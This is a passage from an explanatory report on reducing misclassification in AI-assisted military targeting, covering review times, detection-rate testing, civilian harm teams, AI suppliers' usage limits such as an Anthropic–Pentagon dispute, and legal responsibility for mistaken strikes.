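| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Mostly not | Two-year mandate from November, legal force undecided |
| UN exchanges on military AI | Yes | Informal meeting in June |
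| Senate draft of the defence bill | Possibly, depending on definitions | Apparently still under negotiation in early December |

### What commanders can change without a new law

Commanders can give their staff more time without a new treaty or statute. A minimum review time also limits the number of targets approved. If each target must receive at least 30 minutes of review, 20 analysts working 12 hours can approve at most 480 a day. Because 30 minutes is too long when a launcher may fire within ten, commanders can apply the minimum only to targets planned in advance and record each exception with its reason. A more basic weakness is that a reviewer can spend half an hour on a file that contains only the old label, so the rule should also name an outside source that the reviewer has to consult.

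Vetting is reportedly optional under US doctrine but could become mandatory for every target planned in advance. Planners may object that it duplicates other reviews and could delay a surprise attack. Reviewing the same file repeatedly does add little, as the earlier example of five reviewers showed, so vetting staff need their own access to imagery and public records. The risk of delaying a surprise attack is small if they vet long-standing targets before a crisis begins.

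A force can also stop judging its staff by the number of targets they produce. Commanders reasonably want figures that show whether a campaign is making progress. But punishing errors may only teach people to hide them. One alternative is to measure how well reviewers catch errors, which Wolf calls the detection rate. Airports do something similar by inserting fictional images of weapons into the pictures baggage screeners see.

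A test team can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by adding files on known civilian buildings to a target list, under safeguards that prevent anyone from attacking the buildings. If reviewers reject 20 of 50 planted files, their detection rate is 40 per cent. If they also reject 30 real errors, the list probably contained about 75 real errors, and about 45 are still on it. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. The test warns the commander before the strikes and rewards staff for finding mistakes.

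Records would make later investigations possible. For each target, the system could automatically save the score, the threshold, the software version, the date of the newest evidence and how long each reviewer had the file open. Officers may worry about leaks, or about lawyers second-guessing them years later. Classifying the records can reduce the risk of leaks. Allowing later legal scrutiny is partly the purpose of keeping records, which would also protect an officer who had checked properly. Without records, a military may be unable to say whether AI played any part in a strike, as happened after the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

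Investigating every mistaken strike takes people away from an ongoing war. It also depends on someone reporting the mistake, which is least likely in remote places. A force could limit the work by fully investigating the known cases and a random sample of strikes that drew no complaints. If investigators found 10 mistakes in a sample of 200, the error rate among all such strikes would probably be between 3 and 9 per cent. Staff outside the command that ordered the strikes should investigate, since that command has an interest in finding few errors.

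### Civilian harm teams

Specialists in civilian harm do many of these tasks. Before a strike, they map where people live, how they move, and which buildings provide water or medical care. They also question assumptions about who is using a site. Afterwards, they assess reports of casualties and pass the lessons on to planners. They advise on strikes but do not approve them, so their influence depends on whether commanders involve them.

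In August 2022, a year after the strike in Kabul, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan to place such specialists throughout the armed forces. The plan included teams to study the civilian environment, measures against confirmation bias, a common system for investigating reported harm and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The cuts under Hegseth undid most of this and, before the war with Iran, left Central Command with one specialist instead of ten.

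Civilian harm teams can do much of their work before a war. At two hours per target, ten people working 12-hour days could check 1,000 targets in about 17 days, compared with 167 days for one person. Some of the targets for the first day in Iran had been in databases for years, so the larger team could have checked those without delaying any strikes. This weakens the argument for the cuts, which is that every extra adviser slows a decision for which the commander already has lawyers and intelligence staff.

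The value of these teams is harder to prove than their capacity, because they had only a few years to operate and nobody has published a comparison of error rates with and without them. Similar analysis helped to reduce civilian harm in Afghanistan, but that work preceded the 2022 programme.

### Limits set by AI companies

Suppliers can refuse certain uses of their products. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its Project Maven contract after employees protested, and it promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025.

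In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

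The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use AI in either way, and that no company should dictate how the military makes operational decisions. On this view, elected officials and the courts decide what a military may do, and commanders cannot depend on software whose supplier may object during an operation. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

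Both sides have a point. Anthropic knew its model's weaknesses better than its customer did, and no law specifically required the Pentagon to prove that a model was reliable enough. But the judgment of a few executives whom voters cannot remove is a poor substitute for such a law, and a company's limits stop applying once the customer finds another supplier.

The dispute mattered less for misclassification than the publicity suggests. Anthropic's exception for weapons concerned systems that attack without a person's decision. It did not rule out ranking targets or summarizing intelligence for officers to approve, which Claude reportedly did in the Iran campaign. A supplier that wanted to reduce misclassification could require its customer to measure error rates and keep records, but it would have difficulty enforcing these terms because it may not be able to see how the military uses its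 software on classified networks.

### Who answers for a mistaken strike

An officer who kills civilians through an honest mistake has usually not committed a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, the crime is intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects. Someone who sincerely believes that a school is a barracks lacks that intent. Without the intent requirement, soldiers could face prison for reasonable decisions that turned out badly.

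Courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. The International Criminal Court has generally read its own statute as requiring more than recklessness. The UN finding on Minab rests on recklessness, so it would not necessarily support a conviction at the International Criminal Court. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member of that court.

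Error rates make it harder to judge whether a commander knowingly took a risk. A commander who approves strikes on 1,000 people from a list he knows is 10 per cent wrong can be almost certain that about 100 of them are civilians, yet each target is 90 per cent likely to be a fighter. If a court considers each strike separately, he may seem to have acted on good evidence every time, but if it considers his decision to use the list without further checks, it would find that he accepted about 100 wrongful attacks in advance.

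A commander's knowledge that a targeting system makes errors cannot be enough to establish recklessness, since every method of targeting makes some. The case is much stronger if he had time for a check that would have removed many of the errors and ordered his staff to skip it, or if he lowered the threshold for selecting targets only because he needed more of them. A commander who avoids finding out the error rate should not be better off than one who knows it. Some legal systems treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but an officer who never thought to ask is more likely to be negligent than reckless.

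| Who | What they control | What could make them answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst or reviewer | Checking and approving a file | Ignoring signs of civilian use |
| Commander | Threshold, review time, decision to attack | Knowing that many targets are wrong and skipping feasible checks |
| Senior official | Deadlines, staffing, measures of success | Knowing that orders or cuts would leave targets unchecked |
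| Developer or company | Testing, warnings, design of the display | Concealing known errors, or knowingly assisting unlawful attacks |
| State | Its armed forces as a whole | Any violation by those forces, including a failure to verify |

A senior official who cuts staff is more likely to answer to a legislature than to a court, because the cut is several steps away from any particular strike. Companies can point to contracts that make the customer responsible for the data, as Palantir did after Minab. Commanders can be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But this rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If everyone involved made an honest mistake, no one had criminal intent, and a program cannot have it.

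Moral responsibility is wider than criminal liability. A person who sets a deadline too short for proper checks can foresee that some errors will get through, without knowing which. That person may deserve more blame than the reviewer who had 20 seconds for each file, even if no court could convict either of them. The reviewer shares the blame if he knew how little he was checking and said nothing.

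A state violates the law if its forces fail to take a feasible precaution, even if no individual is found guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes parties to a conflict liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Victims' relatives can rarely enforce that rule in court, so payment usually depends on the state admitting what its forces did.
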